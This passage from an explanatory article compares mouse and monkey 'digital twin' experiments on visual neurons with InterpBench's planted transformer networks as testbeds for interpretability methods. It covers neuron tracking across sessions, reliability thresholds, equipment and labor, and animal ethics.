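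The saving requires relying on predictions. Karantzas and colleagues concluded from their twins that many neurons have one feature that excites them and another that suppresses them. They checked part of this against recordings by measuring how far each neuron's responses were concentrated on a few images, first in the predictions for the 1.2 million photographs and then in the recorded responses to 75 or 150 test images. The two measures correlated at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. This supports the twins, but much less directly than showing the neurons new images made to excite or suppress them would.

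### Finding the same neurons again

A test that lasts several days works only if researchers can find the same neurons each day and those neurons still respond the same way. Walker and Sinz matched scans of the tissue, kept most of the microscope's adjustments fixed between days, and moved the monitor to keep the neurons' receptive fields within about 2.5 degrees of its center.

Later sessions included 100 photographs shown ten times each, which took about 15 of the session's 105 minutes. Walker and Sinz compared responses to the repeated images across days and confirmed that the matched cells behaved alike. The MEIs also kept their shape across days. This is good evidence against serious drift during the experiment, at least in the neurons tested.

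The 13-hour test in the example would need seven or eight sessions of that length, which would give the neurons more time to change. Researchers can guard against a general rise or fall in a neuron's activity by showing both images in every session. But if the neuron's preferences change, researchers have to fit the twin again. An artificial network with fixed weights does not change between sessions.

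Researchers can save time by testing only reliable, well-predicted neurons, as Walker and Sinz did. The share of neurons this excludes depends on the brain area. With a threshold of 0.4 for the correlation between predicted and average recorded responses, Karantzas and colleagues kept 98% of the neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4. They think this is mainly because V4 neurons have more complex preferences and the twin lacks information about what surrounds an image and what came before it. The threshold is also not corrected for noise, so it can exclude a noisy neuron even if the twin is good. Results from the selected V4 neurons may therefore not hold for the excluded ones.

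### Equipment, labor and animals

The table compares the resources for Walker and Sinz's main experiment with those for the planted networks in InterpBench. The session lengths are calculated from the number of images and the time per image.

| | Inception loop (Walker and Sinz) | InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 5 mice | 86 networks |
| Main equipment | Two-photon microscope | One RTX A6000 graphics processor |
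| Time | 90 minutes on the first day, then one or two sessions of 105 minutes per mouse | Usually 1 to 8 hours of training per network |
| Parts tested | 150 neurons per mouse | Any attention head or MLP |
| Repeats of each synthesized image or input | 20 per session | 1 |

In the mouse experiment, researchers showed images for about 21 hours over 13 recording sessions. Training the 16 main InterpBench networks, at 1 to 8 hours each, would take 16 to 128 hours. Planted networks are therefore not necessarily faster to make, especially since many attempts can fail, as Tan and colleagues found when they tried to enlarge the collection. But the training needs little supervision, and anyone can download the finished networks to test a new method. Testing a new image-synthesis method on neurons requires more sessions with a living animal.

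Training a twin also takes computing power. Walker and Sinz trained theirs overnight, but Willeke and colleagues used 8 to 80 H100 processors, depending on network size. The largest brain models therefore need far more hardware than InterpBench's small transformers.

Labor is harder to compare. In the mouse experiment, one person performed the surgeries and recordings with help from three colleagues, and others built the models and analyzed the data. For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues wrote the training code, chose settings for each task and checked the finished networks, though GPT-4 wrote some of the programs. Walker and Sinz report neither working hours nor spending, so their study can't be used to compare costs in dollars.

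The ethical concerns are all about the animals. Walker and Sinz anesthetized mice, opened a 4-millimeter hole in each skull above the visual cortex, and later fixed the animals' heads in place above a treadmill for the recordings. An animal care committee approved the procedures. Karantzas and colleagues used recordings from two monkeys for each brain area, but they took the V1 recordings from an earlier study and so didn't have to repeat that work.

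Such an experiment is much easier to justify when it also reveals something about the brain, as the unexpected shapes of the MEIs did, than when it only compares two interpretability methods and one of them has already failed on a planted network. Researchers can also reuse existing recordings. The data that Willeke and colleagues have promised to release include responses to model-generated images, which could help test twins without using more animals. But existing recordings don't include responses to the new images that a new synthesis method produces.
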